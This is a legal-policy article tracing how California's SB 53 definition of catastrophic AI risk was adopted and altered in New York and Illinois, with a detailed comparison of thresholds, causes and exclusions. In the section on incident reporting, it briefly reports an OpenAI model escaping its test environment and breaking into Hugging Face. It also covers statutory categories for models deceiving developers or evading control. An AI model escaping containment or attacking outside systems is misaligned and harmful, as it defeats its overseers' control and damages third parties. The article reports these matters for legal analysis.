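# How weapons-based definitions of AI catastrophe spread from California and New York to other states, Congress and other countries

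## What is a weapons-based definition of AI catastrophe?

A weapons-based definition of AI catastrophe is a passage in a statute that specifies which disasters the law covers and lists mass-casualty weapons among their possible causes. Most such passages also list cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, and a system escaping human control. They appear in frontier AI laws, which regulate the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed amendments aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois became the third state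 to enact such a law in the summer of 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Whom a frontier AI law binds

State legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills, many of them about particular uses of the technology. A frontier AI law instead regulates the developer of the underlying model, however customers use it. SB 53, available in an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its scope with three terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later rounds of fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and most of the duties fall on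 companies of that size. When the law was new, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold, though they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

These thresholds determine which companies must comply, and the definition of catastrophe determines which risks they must guard against. California's legislature required each large developer to write and follow its own safety plan, without prescribing the tests or safeguards it must use. If the developer could also choose which risks to address, it could comply by publishing a careful plan about offensive language. The definition also protects the company, because the state can fine it only for failures connected with a bounded set of risks, not for every harm that somebody might trace to a chatbot.

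### The four pieces of the definition

California's term is "catastrophic risk", and New York's amended act defines it in almost the same words. The definition is one long sentence and a short list of exceptions. It has four parts: the size of the harm, the causal link, the listed causes and the exclusions.

The harm must reach one of two sizes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion, with intangible property included. It must arise from a single incident, so a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would probably not qualify, even though they total $2 billion. A separate section of the statute excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a collapse in a company's share price after an attack does not count.

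The causal link has two parts. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, and the model itself must do one of the listed things in the incident. The definition covers a risk, so it can apply before anyone is harmed, provided the risk is "foreseeable and material". The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a stricter causal test. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

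The listed causes give the weapons-based definition its name, though weapons are only one entry. In California's list, a frontier model can bring about the harm in any of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
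- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons are usually abbreviated as CBRN, which covers poison gases and nerve agents, disease organisms and toxins, devices that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear bombs. But an AI system that killed 60 patients by attacking a hospital network on its own would also meet the definition, even though no CBRN weapon was involved.

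The entries carry different conditions. The weapons entry can apply even when a human is in charge throughout and the model only gives advice. The entries for cyberattacks and crimes require the model to act without meaningful oversight, so a billion-dollar attack in which a hacker steers the model step by step seems to fall outside the definition, unless the model also evades someone's control. Advice on a conventional truck bomb is not on the list, whatever the death toll. Nor is political manipulation, which the European Union's code of practice for such models covers, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in its comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework*.

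The definition excludes three kinds of risk that would otherwise fit. The first is risk from information the model gives out that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if the information is in a chemistry textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model in combination with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution from the developer.

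The definition requires all four elements together, and summaries of SB 53 often misstate them. Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty threshold and the causes as alternatives; on that reading, expert help with a weapon would be catastrophic even if it could hurt only one person. In one passage, CSIS gives the threshold as deaths "and" $1 billion in damages, although the statute requires either deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Singer and Phillips-Robins write of "economic damages", which is broader than damage to property, since a shop that loses a week's sales has suffered an economic loss even if its property is intact. These errors aren't serious in an explainer, but in a comparison of statutes' wording, each would create a false difference or hide a real one.

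### What the definition controls

SB 53 is a transparency law and does not prohibit anyone from building or releasing a dangerous model. The definition has legal effect through the other clauses that use the term.

The most important of these covers the published safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework and describes as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risk from models that only its own staff use. The company must therefore address biological weapons and loss of control, but not biased hiring. The same limit applies to the report that accompanies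 each new model, in which large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and to the summaries about internal use that they send to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

The definition also affects which incidents developers must report. California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", two of which depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, and these count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering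 it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York kept the 24-hour rule but shortened the ordinary deadline to 72 hours.

The gaps in this definition became clear in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the episode and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought this was a mistake. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks as a cause of catastrophe, but a break-in that injures nobody and destroys less than $1 billion of property falls below its threshold. Loss of control without an injury is not reportable either. OpenAI then called for an amendment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California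 to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, regardless of the number of casualties or the dollar value of the damage.

The definition also determines which false statements the state can punish. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones are subject to the prohibition but not to that fine. The prohibition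 does not cover false claims about a model's accuracy or its handling of private data, though other laws may well do so.

Whistleblower protection also relies on the definition. Employers may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting dangers that result from a catastrophic risk. Some bills elsewhere use similar wording for a different purpose, to limit developers' protection from lawsuits.

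### Preemption

Congress can displace state laws of this sort, which is called preemption, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over contrary state law. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains explicit language displacing state law. It is implied when the intent to displace state law is implicit in the structure and purpose of the federal law, for example because federal rules fill the whole field or because nobody could obey both sets of rules. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and a separate clause lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. California also bars cities and counties from adopting their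 own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so the definition of catastrophic risk also determines what that ban covers.

### How to recognise a copied definition

Two legal texts can resemble each other in three ways. A verbatim copy repeats its source except for changes that local drafting conventions require, such as "General Assembly" for "Legislature" or numbers in words instead of digits. An altered copy keeps the sentence and its distinctive phrases but changes one element, for example by raising the casualty figure or adding an exclusion. Parallel texts are similar because both drafters drew on the same older document or the same advisers, and the drafters may not have seen each other's bills.

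Bills may share a computing threshold because they drew on a common source. CSIS traces the figure in most state bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, so two states that both use 10^26 operations may each have taken it from the order rather than from each other. Advocacy groups can also be a common source. An analysis from the California Legislature lists three organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53, and a group that takes one draft to several legislatures will produce matching bills.

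Identical wording shows that two laws are connected, since nobody writes a sentence as long and odd as California's twice by chance, but it does not show which law copied the other. The definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version that the Senate sent to the House before it became law, matches California's and New York's equally well, so the drafters could have taken it from either. Other clauses are closer to one state's law than the other's. The bill sets the deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, which is the phrasing of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and not of California's SB 53. It also has a sentence encouraging developers to report incidents with models below the frontier, which is in California's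 law but not New York's. The Illinois drafters seem to have used both, which is consistent with the Daily Herald's account that the bill was modeled on those of the two states.

Small differences in wording are often better evidence of which text a bill copied than whole shared paragraphs. In its findings, California's legislature wrote that it intended more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" the care that developers take. New York's version replaces "but" with "and". House Bill 4705, another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, and its Senate counterpart, SB 3261, both have "but". They also keep a finding about smaller companies' models that New York dropped. A drafter might restore "but" by accident, but together with the extra finding it is strong evidence that the wording came from California's text. California's SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk twice,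 with slightly different wording. The main definition has "if the conduct had been committed by a human", while the whistleblower chapter has "if committed by a human". New York's act and SB 315 both follow the longer form.

Dates help show which bill borrowed from which, provided they belong to the version that contains the shared text. Illinois's SB 315 was introduced in January 2025, eight months before California enacted SB 53, but Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology legislation, records that a floor amendment replaced the whole bill in May 2026. That amendment, filed on May 11 according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), added the definition, so the earlier introduction date is not evidence that California borrowed it from Illinois. The wording of SB 53 also changed. An earlier version, in a California State Assembly committee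 analysis, applied the definition to a "large developer" and a "foundation model", where the main definition now has "frontier developer" and "frontier model". A bill elsewhere that has "large developer" there probably derives from the draft rather than the law.

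## How did California and New York arrive at nearly the same definition?

New York's legislature wrote its own definition of AI catastrophe in June 2025 and replaced it with California's the following winter. The new definition is broader in several respects, but the duties that depend on it are lighter. For example, a chemical attack that seriously injures 70 people meets the casualty threshold in the new definition, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, but not the one in the original.

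### From the SB 1047 veto to two bills in 2025

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote an earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. SB 53 kept that aim but dropped the strongest measures. Unlike SB 1047, it does not make developers liable for harm from their models, according to TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. SB 1047 had also originally prohibited developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that SB 53 has no such ban, while the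 RAISE Act had one when New York's legislature passed it.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. In a press release, Wiener quoted a passage from the report about growing evidence that AI models add to the risk of CBRN weapons in the hands of novices, and growing evidence for concerns about loss of control. SB 53's list of causes covers both dangers. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed on June 12, 2025, included weapons in its definition but not loss of control.

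Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, after the legislature agreed to amend it.

### How California's threshold fell from 100 people to 50

An earlier version of California's bill set its threshold at more than 100 people killed or injured, close to New York's figure. Its whistleblower provisions referred to a "critical risk", which TechCrunch reported meant contributing to more than 100 deaths or injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The safety-plan provisions used the same figures for "catastrophic risk", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In that version, the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability".

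The enacted law kept only the draft's reference to a single incident. If someone used a model to help poison 30 people in each of four cities over a month, the draft would have counted all 120 victims together as part of one scheme. Under the enacted law, a court might well treat the poisonings as four incidents, each too small to meet the definition.

The definition had its final form by September 5, 2025, including "more than 50 people" and "expert-level assistance". LegiScan's *CA SB53* records amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, and one of them almost certainly lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. MultiState's version, which had the 100-person threshold, still let California's attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered and still relied on "dangerous capability". The committee's September analysis lists both among the things legislators removed after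 its July hearing.

September 5 is the most likely date, because the analysis mentions amendments printed late the previous week. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill on the floor since July, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Another analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, attributes the whole transparency act to the September 5 amendments. This is an overstatement, because MultiState had already described a version with safety plans and transparency reports, so we can't use this analysis to date individual phrases.

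The committee presented the changes as a response to opponents, and nearly all the changes narrowed the bill. Legislators dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also added the exclusions for publicly accessible information and lawful federal activity, and the rule that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage. But they also halved the number of casualties required, which broadened the definition to cover smaller disasters. The committee did not list or explain this change. One guess is that legislators accepted the lower number in exchange for the stricter single-incident test.

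The phrase "expert-level assistance" probably predates September. The committee wrote that the amendments merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. The causes in the final text look like a list of capabilities: giving expert help with weapons, committing crimes without supervision and evading control. The drafters most likely moved the phrase from the first definition to the second.

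The whistleblower chapter of the enacted law seems to preserve part of the earlier draft. Its separate definition of catastrophic risk uses "foundation model" throughout, while the main definition uses "frontier model". A foundation model can fall below the computing threshold for frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's published safety plan need not cover it. The chapter also counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if the theft damages only property, while the main chapter requires death or bodily injury. The legislature may have wanted broader protection for employees, or the September edits may not have reached this chapter.

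### The June 2025 definition beside California's

In the autumn of 2025, the two states' definitions differed in almost every element. In the table below, the New York column follows Gluck's summary of the June text. The quoted phrases in the California column come from the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Element | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
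|---|---|---|
| Defined term | Critical harm, meaning the event itself | Catastrophic risk, meaning "a foreseeable and material risk" of such an event |
| Casualties | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | "more than 50 people" dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or loss of property | "more than one billion dollars" in damage to or loss of property, which may be "tangible or intangible" |
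| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon |
| Crimes and cyberattacks | A model's conduct, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime if a human committed it | Conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense" |
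| Evasion of control | Not a listed cause | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Single incident | Not required | Harm "arising from a single incident" |
| Causal test | The developer's creation, use, storage or release of the model must cause or materially enable the harm, with further conditions if another person inflicts it | The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" must "materially contribute" to the harm |
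| Exclusions | None, apart from the conditions on harm that another person inflicts | Information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model; "lawful activity of the federal government"; harm from a model "in combination with other software" to which the model did not materially contribute |

California's definition is broader on casualties because it applies when fewer people are hurt, although Gluck calls its threshold "higher". The monetary thresholds are almost equal, but New York's reference to rights in money might have covered purely financial losses that do not count as property damage in California.

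The weapons entries are harder to rank. Gluck first described California's "expert-level assistance" as a lower bar than New York's requirement that the developer's activity cause or materially enable the harm. In the edition she published after Hochul signed the act, she called the same phrase a relatively high standard. Both descriptions make sense because California's test is the quality of the help, while New York's is its effect. A model that gave an attacker one elementary but decisive fact might have materially enabled an attack without giving expert-level assistance. Excellent advice, on the other hand, might not have materially enabled an attack that was likely to succeed anyway. California's entry also covers help given to novices, who worried the state's working group, because "expert-level" describes the help rather than the person receiving it.

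"Use" and "release" also differ slightly, because "release" fits a gas or a disease organism better than a nuclear bomb. If terrorists stole a finished nuclear bomb and a model helped them detonate it, New York's June wording, which said "use", would clearly have applied. Under California's wording, a lawyer could argue that detonating a bomb is not "releasing" it.

New York's crime clause was broader than California's. If an AI system controlling a fleet of drones set fire to $2 billion worth of empty warehouses, without hacking anything or escaping anyone's control, New York's June definition would have covered the fire because arson is a crime. California's definition would not, because it lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft alongside cyberattacks. This reading of New York's clause relies on Gluck's summary, which may leave out limits in the June text, since it also reduces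 California's four crimes to the single word "crime."

New York's June act included loss of control in its definition of a "safety incident", which developers had to report. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the escape of a model's weights, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Loss of control could therefore be a warning sign under the act, but it was not one of the ways critical harm itself could come about.

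The causal test was probably the most important difference in weapons cases, since a human attacker is almost always involved. When another person inflicted the harm, the June text attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it. The attacker's conduct also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and it had to be something that reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated. A developer could argue that an attack was possible but not probable, because few of its millions of users are terrorists. SB 53 gives much less room for that argument, because it requires the risk to be foreseeable but doesn't require any particular attack to be probable.

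### A chemical release that injures 70 people

Suppose a small group releases toxic gas in a crowded railway station after planning the release with a frontier model's help. The gas seriously injures seventy people, kills nobody, and does little property damage.

Under SB 53, 70 injuries exceed the threshold, and one release is a single incident. The statute does not define a chemical weapon, but a toxic gas released to hurt people is one in the ordinary sense. Advice on producing or dispersing the gas at the level of a trained chemist would be expert-level assistance, while a list of the station's busiest hours would not. If the advice was expert and made a real difference, and the risk was foreseeable, a catastrophic risk has come about, and the developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The attack alone does not put the developer in breach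 of SB 53, but a large developer could be fined for failing to report it or for having ignored its own safety plan.

Under the June version of the RAISE Act, the attack is not a critical harm, however good the model's advice was, because 70 injuries are too few and the property damage is far below $1 billion. The developer might still have had to report it, because "safety incident" also covered unauthorized use of a model that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An attack that injures 70 people could easily be evidence that the next one might injure 100. The act's ban on deployment could also have applied to this model, because the ban depended on whether releasing the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of how many people an attacker had already hurt.

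Now suppose the model's instructions were already available in a published handbook. The same 70 people are injured, but SB 53 excludes the risk if the model's information is in "substantially similar form" to the handbook's. But if the model collected fragments from a dozen papers, corrected their mistakes and turned them into a plan for this station, the plan was arguably not publicly accessible in a similar form. The exclusion also covers only information that the model outputs, so it would not obviously help a developer whose model had also ordered the equipment.

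The handbook makes no difference under the June RAISE Act, because 70 casualties are still too few. It would have mattered indirectly in a larger attack. Gluck lists no exclusion for public information in the June text, but a developer could have argued that its model was not a substantial factor because the attackers could have used the handbook.

### Why the governor required a change

A New York governor can agree with legislators on changes to a bill they have already passed, and then sign it. The legislature enacts the changes in a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

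In that sentence she objected to the obligations and did not mention the definition of critical harm. But the definition determined how far the obligations extended, including the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that misjudged which disasters counted might have violated that ban by releasing a model, whereas under California's law the same mistake might only have left something out of its safety plan.

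California's text was more specific on several of these points. It named the crimes, required the help with weapons to be expert-level, counted only harm from a single incident and listed exclusions. California had also already enacted it, for largely the same companies that New York wanted to regulate. By adopting it, New York spared those companies from having to assess each model against two different definitions of catastrophe.

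The change broadened New York's definition by lowering the casualty threshold, adding evasion of control and removing the extra conditions on harm that another person inflicts. It also narrowed the definition, especially by shortening the list of crimes and adding an exclusion for public information. The larger concession was in the duties, because the amended act does not ban deployment.

The legislature made the change through Senate Bill 8828, which repeals the June article and adds a new one under the same number. The New York State Senate (2026) printed the bill on January 8, 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. PolicyRisk lists only one version of the bill, so the January print appears to contain the wording that became law.

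New York's original definition may technically have been in force for about a week. The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from December 19, that was March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. The amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, when the replacement also takes effect, so it is unlikely that anyone will ever have to apply the original.

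### What still differs

New York's amended act now defines catastrophic risk in the same words and order as SB 53, apart from minor drafting differences. New York writes "fifty" where California has "50", and omits California's bracketed figure after "one billion dollars". California lists the causes and exclusions as separate sentences, while New York joins them with semicolons and an "or" and numbers them differently. In the separate rule on share values, New York changes "does not count" to "shall not count" and "chapter" to "article". None of these differences changes the meaning, so Gluck is right to call the two definitions identical.

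The terms the definition uses match almost as closely. "Property", "foundation model" and "large frontier developer" have the same meaning in both laws, and "frontier model" differs only in a cross-reference and in New York's odd printing of the threshold as "10º26". New York also defines "person", which California's AI chapter does not. In New York's law, the term covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so a government agency that trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer there.

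The same sentence covers different cases in the two states because the surrounding provisions differ. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts the state's Empire AI consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. SB 53 has neither limit. New York also has no second definition for whistleblowers, because the legislature removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An employee's report about a smaller model may be protected in California but has no equivalent protection in New York's act.

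Courts could also interpret the shared words differently. California's legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and New York's did not. California's findings give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as examples of what the legislature feared. New York copied the beginning of that finding but stopped at the words "catastrophic risks", leaving out the examples. A judge deciding a borderline case has more evidence of the legislature's purpose in California than in New York.

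In New York's June text, the rule about other people's acts made the attacker's role part of the definition. The amended act removes that rule from the definition but preserves a related argument that a large developer can make in its defence. Under one clause, nothing in the act prevents the developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no such clause.

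New York allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the subjects in their safety plans, while California asks how they "approach" them. Gluck thinks the different verb may have no practical effect, though it might suggest that New York expects developers to say more about implementation.

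New York has more ways to keep its definition up to date. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The new office within New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the article, possibly including the definition. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have the office revise the regulations under that bill as scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes. The office's rules could lead New York to apply the shared wording differently from California, though they could not change the statutory definition.

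## Which states copied California's definition, and what did they add to it?

Illinois copied California's definition in full in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Capitol News Illinois, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to July 7. The act's additions are outside the definition, and the largest is a yearly independent audit of the biggest developers. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, also kept the definition but added a separate risk, that a chatbot harms a child. Bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee also cover both catastrophic risk and chatbot harm to children.

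### The definition in the enacted Illinois act

Illinois's law, Public Act 104-0538, copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, including its thresholds, three listed causes and three exclusions. The two definitions differ only in how they write the $1 billion figure and how they label and punctuate their lists. The engrossed text that the Illinois Senate sent to the House has the same definition, so the House did not change it.

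Even a verbatim definition can cover different cases if the terms inside it differ. Three of them do.

The most important term is "frontier developer", because a catastrophic risk has to come from a frontier developer's activities. In California, the term covers a person who has begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois dropped the reference to intention and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with computing power that meets the threshold. The difference could matter to a company that is a third of the way through a training run it plans to take past 10^26 operations. California's definition already covers that company because of its plan, but in Illinois the company could argue that it is not yet a frontier developer, since a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that amount.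 The argument is not strong, because "initiates" would have little purpose if the law applied only to finished training runs.

Illinois also widened an exception in California's definition of "deploy". In California, giving a model to outsiders isn't deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. Giving a university group early access to a model for research therefore isn't deployment in Illinois. The change has little effect on the definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers risks from a developer's development, storage or use of a model.

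The third term is "person", which Illinois, like New York, limits to individuals and nongovernmental bodies.

An Illinois judge would also have less help with a borderline case than a Californian one, because SB 315 has no legislative findings.

### Does "theft by false pretense" exist in Illinois?

The definition's entry for unsupervised crimes lists "theft, including theft by false pretense". It does not specify whose criminal law applies, and an Illinois court would presumably apply Illinois law.

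Illinois's SB 315 carried over the California term "theft by false pretense", which Illinois's own theft statute does not use. In California, this is an established form of theft, which a person commits by lying to an owner to get property. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Theft*, section 16-1 of the state's criminal code, a person commits theft by knowingly obtaining control over an owner's property "by deception", among other ways, and the sentencing provisions call this "theft by deception". The state's model jury instruction, the Illinois Courts' *Definition Of Theft By Deception Of Property Not Exceeding $500* (2017), uses the same name.

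This probably makes little practical difference. Suppose a frontier model runs a company's accounts unsupervised, sends forged invoices to a bank and obtains $1.2 billion in a single transfer. A person who did this would have obtained control over the bank's money by deception. Illinois would also require proof of the person's state of mind, usually an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently, but under the definition the court imagines a human offender, and it could infer the intent from the forgery. The conduct would therefore be theft in Illinois, and the word "theft" in the definition already covers it, because false pretense is listed only as an example of theft.

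The mismatch would matter more if "theft by false pretense" were the only entry in the list, because a developer could then argue that it refers to no Illinois crime and so has no effect. But the list also includes extortion, and the same section of the code covers part of that entry too, since it counts obtaining control over property "by threat" as theft.

Davis Wright Tremaine correctly calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, but its paraphrase lists the crimes as "murder, assault, fraud, extortion, or theft", and fraud is not in the statute. A false statement that inflates a stock's price can be fraud even if the person who makes it never obtains anyone's property, so a reader who relied on the paraphrase would think that market manipulation by an AI system was a listed cause. Under the statute, it would qualify only if it was also theft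 or one of the other listed acts.

### From SB 3312 to SB 315

SB 315's definition could have come from California or New York, but an earlier Illinois bill shows that it came from California. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who later carried SB 315, introduced SB 3312 on February 3, 2026, under the same title. The Illinois General Assembly's copy of SB 3312 has the same definition of catastrophic risk as the final act. It also has a federal-equivalence clause, under which a federal reporting rule can qualify even if it does not require reports to "the State of California". Whoever adapted California's SB 53 for Illinois evidently forgot to change the state's name there.

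The rest of SB 3312 also follows California's SB 53. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, and the maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, including for repeat violations. Each year, a state technology department would have reviewed the same three definitions as the department in California, which do not include "catastrophic risk". SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". SB 3312 proposed an ILCompute and described it with the same four adjectives. In the rule on share prices, both Illinois bills use California's "does not count" rather than New York's "shall not count".

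Representative Kimberly Du Buclet had filed a similar bill in the House a day earlier. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), HB 4799 would have created a computing cluster called ILCompute and a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the same title as California's law. It would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, whereas SB 3312 sent them to the state's emergency management agency. The title and the cluster make it nearly certain that the bill drew on California's law, but they do not prove that it copied the definition word for word. The House referred the bill to its Rules Committee on February 6, the last action on its record.

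SB 3312 did not become law under its own number either. Edly-Allen moved its text into SB 315, which had begun in January 2025 as a bill about predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). SB 315 had been idle since April 2025, but using it probably saved time. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that it had already cleared a committee and its second reading in March 2025, so it was close to a final Senate vote when the Senate revived it on May 7, 2026. SB 3312 was still in committee with the deadlines approaching.

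Edly-Allen filed four floor amendments to SB 315 between May 11 and May 21. The Senate adopted all four on May 21 and passed the bill the same day, 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. SB 3312, whose contents were already on their way to the House, went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Such a referral usually ends a bill's progress, although SB 315 had come back from the same committee after a year.

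### What changed during the amendments

New York's influence appears in the first amendment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, replaced everything in the old lending bill with a revised SB 3312. The revision corrected "State of California" to "State of Illinois" and dropped California's "Internet" before "website". It also replaced the 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour rule and added a definition of "person" like New York's. Illinois had therefore first adapted California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, and then added parts of New York's.

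The same amendment introduced the audits, for which neither model state had language to copy. It also added whistleblower protections and required large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Under this version, audits would have begun on January 1, 2027. The act required only that auditors follow "best practices", and the state could demand a copy of the auditor's report with only the redactions federal law required.

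Eight days later, a second Illinois General Assembly amendment, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), made the audits more demanding for auditors and easier on developers. It delayed the audits by a year, to January 1, 2028, and did the same for the duty to have a published safety plan. Auditors now needed experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither auditor nor developer could have a financial interest in the other. But developers could now redact trade secrets and security details even from the copy that goes to the state. The amendment also replaced the first version's requirement that auditors list any "instances of noncompliance" with a requirement that they report "material deviations" and judge whether the developer had "substantially complied".

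The second amendment included a passage, removed two days later, under which "frontier developer" did not include the person who originally trained a model "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The drafters presumably meant that a company should not be responsible for copies that outsiders had altered. Read literally, though, the passage meant that once any outsider had modified a model, its original developer would no longer be a frontier developer, and the definition of catastrophic risk depends on that term. Companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download could have escaped the law within hours of a release, because outsiders modify such models almost immediately.

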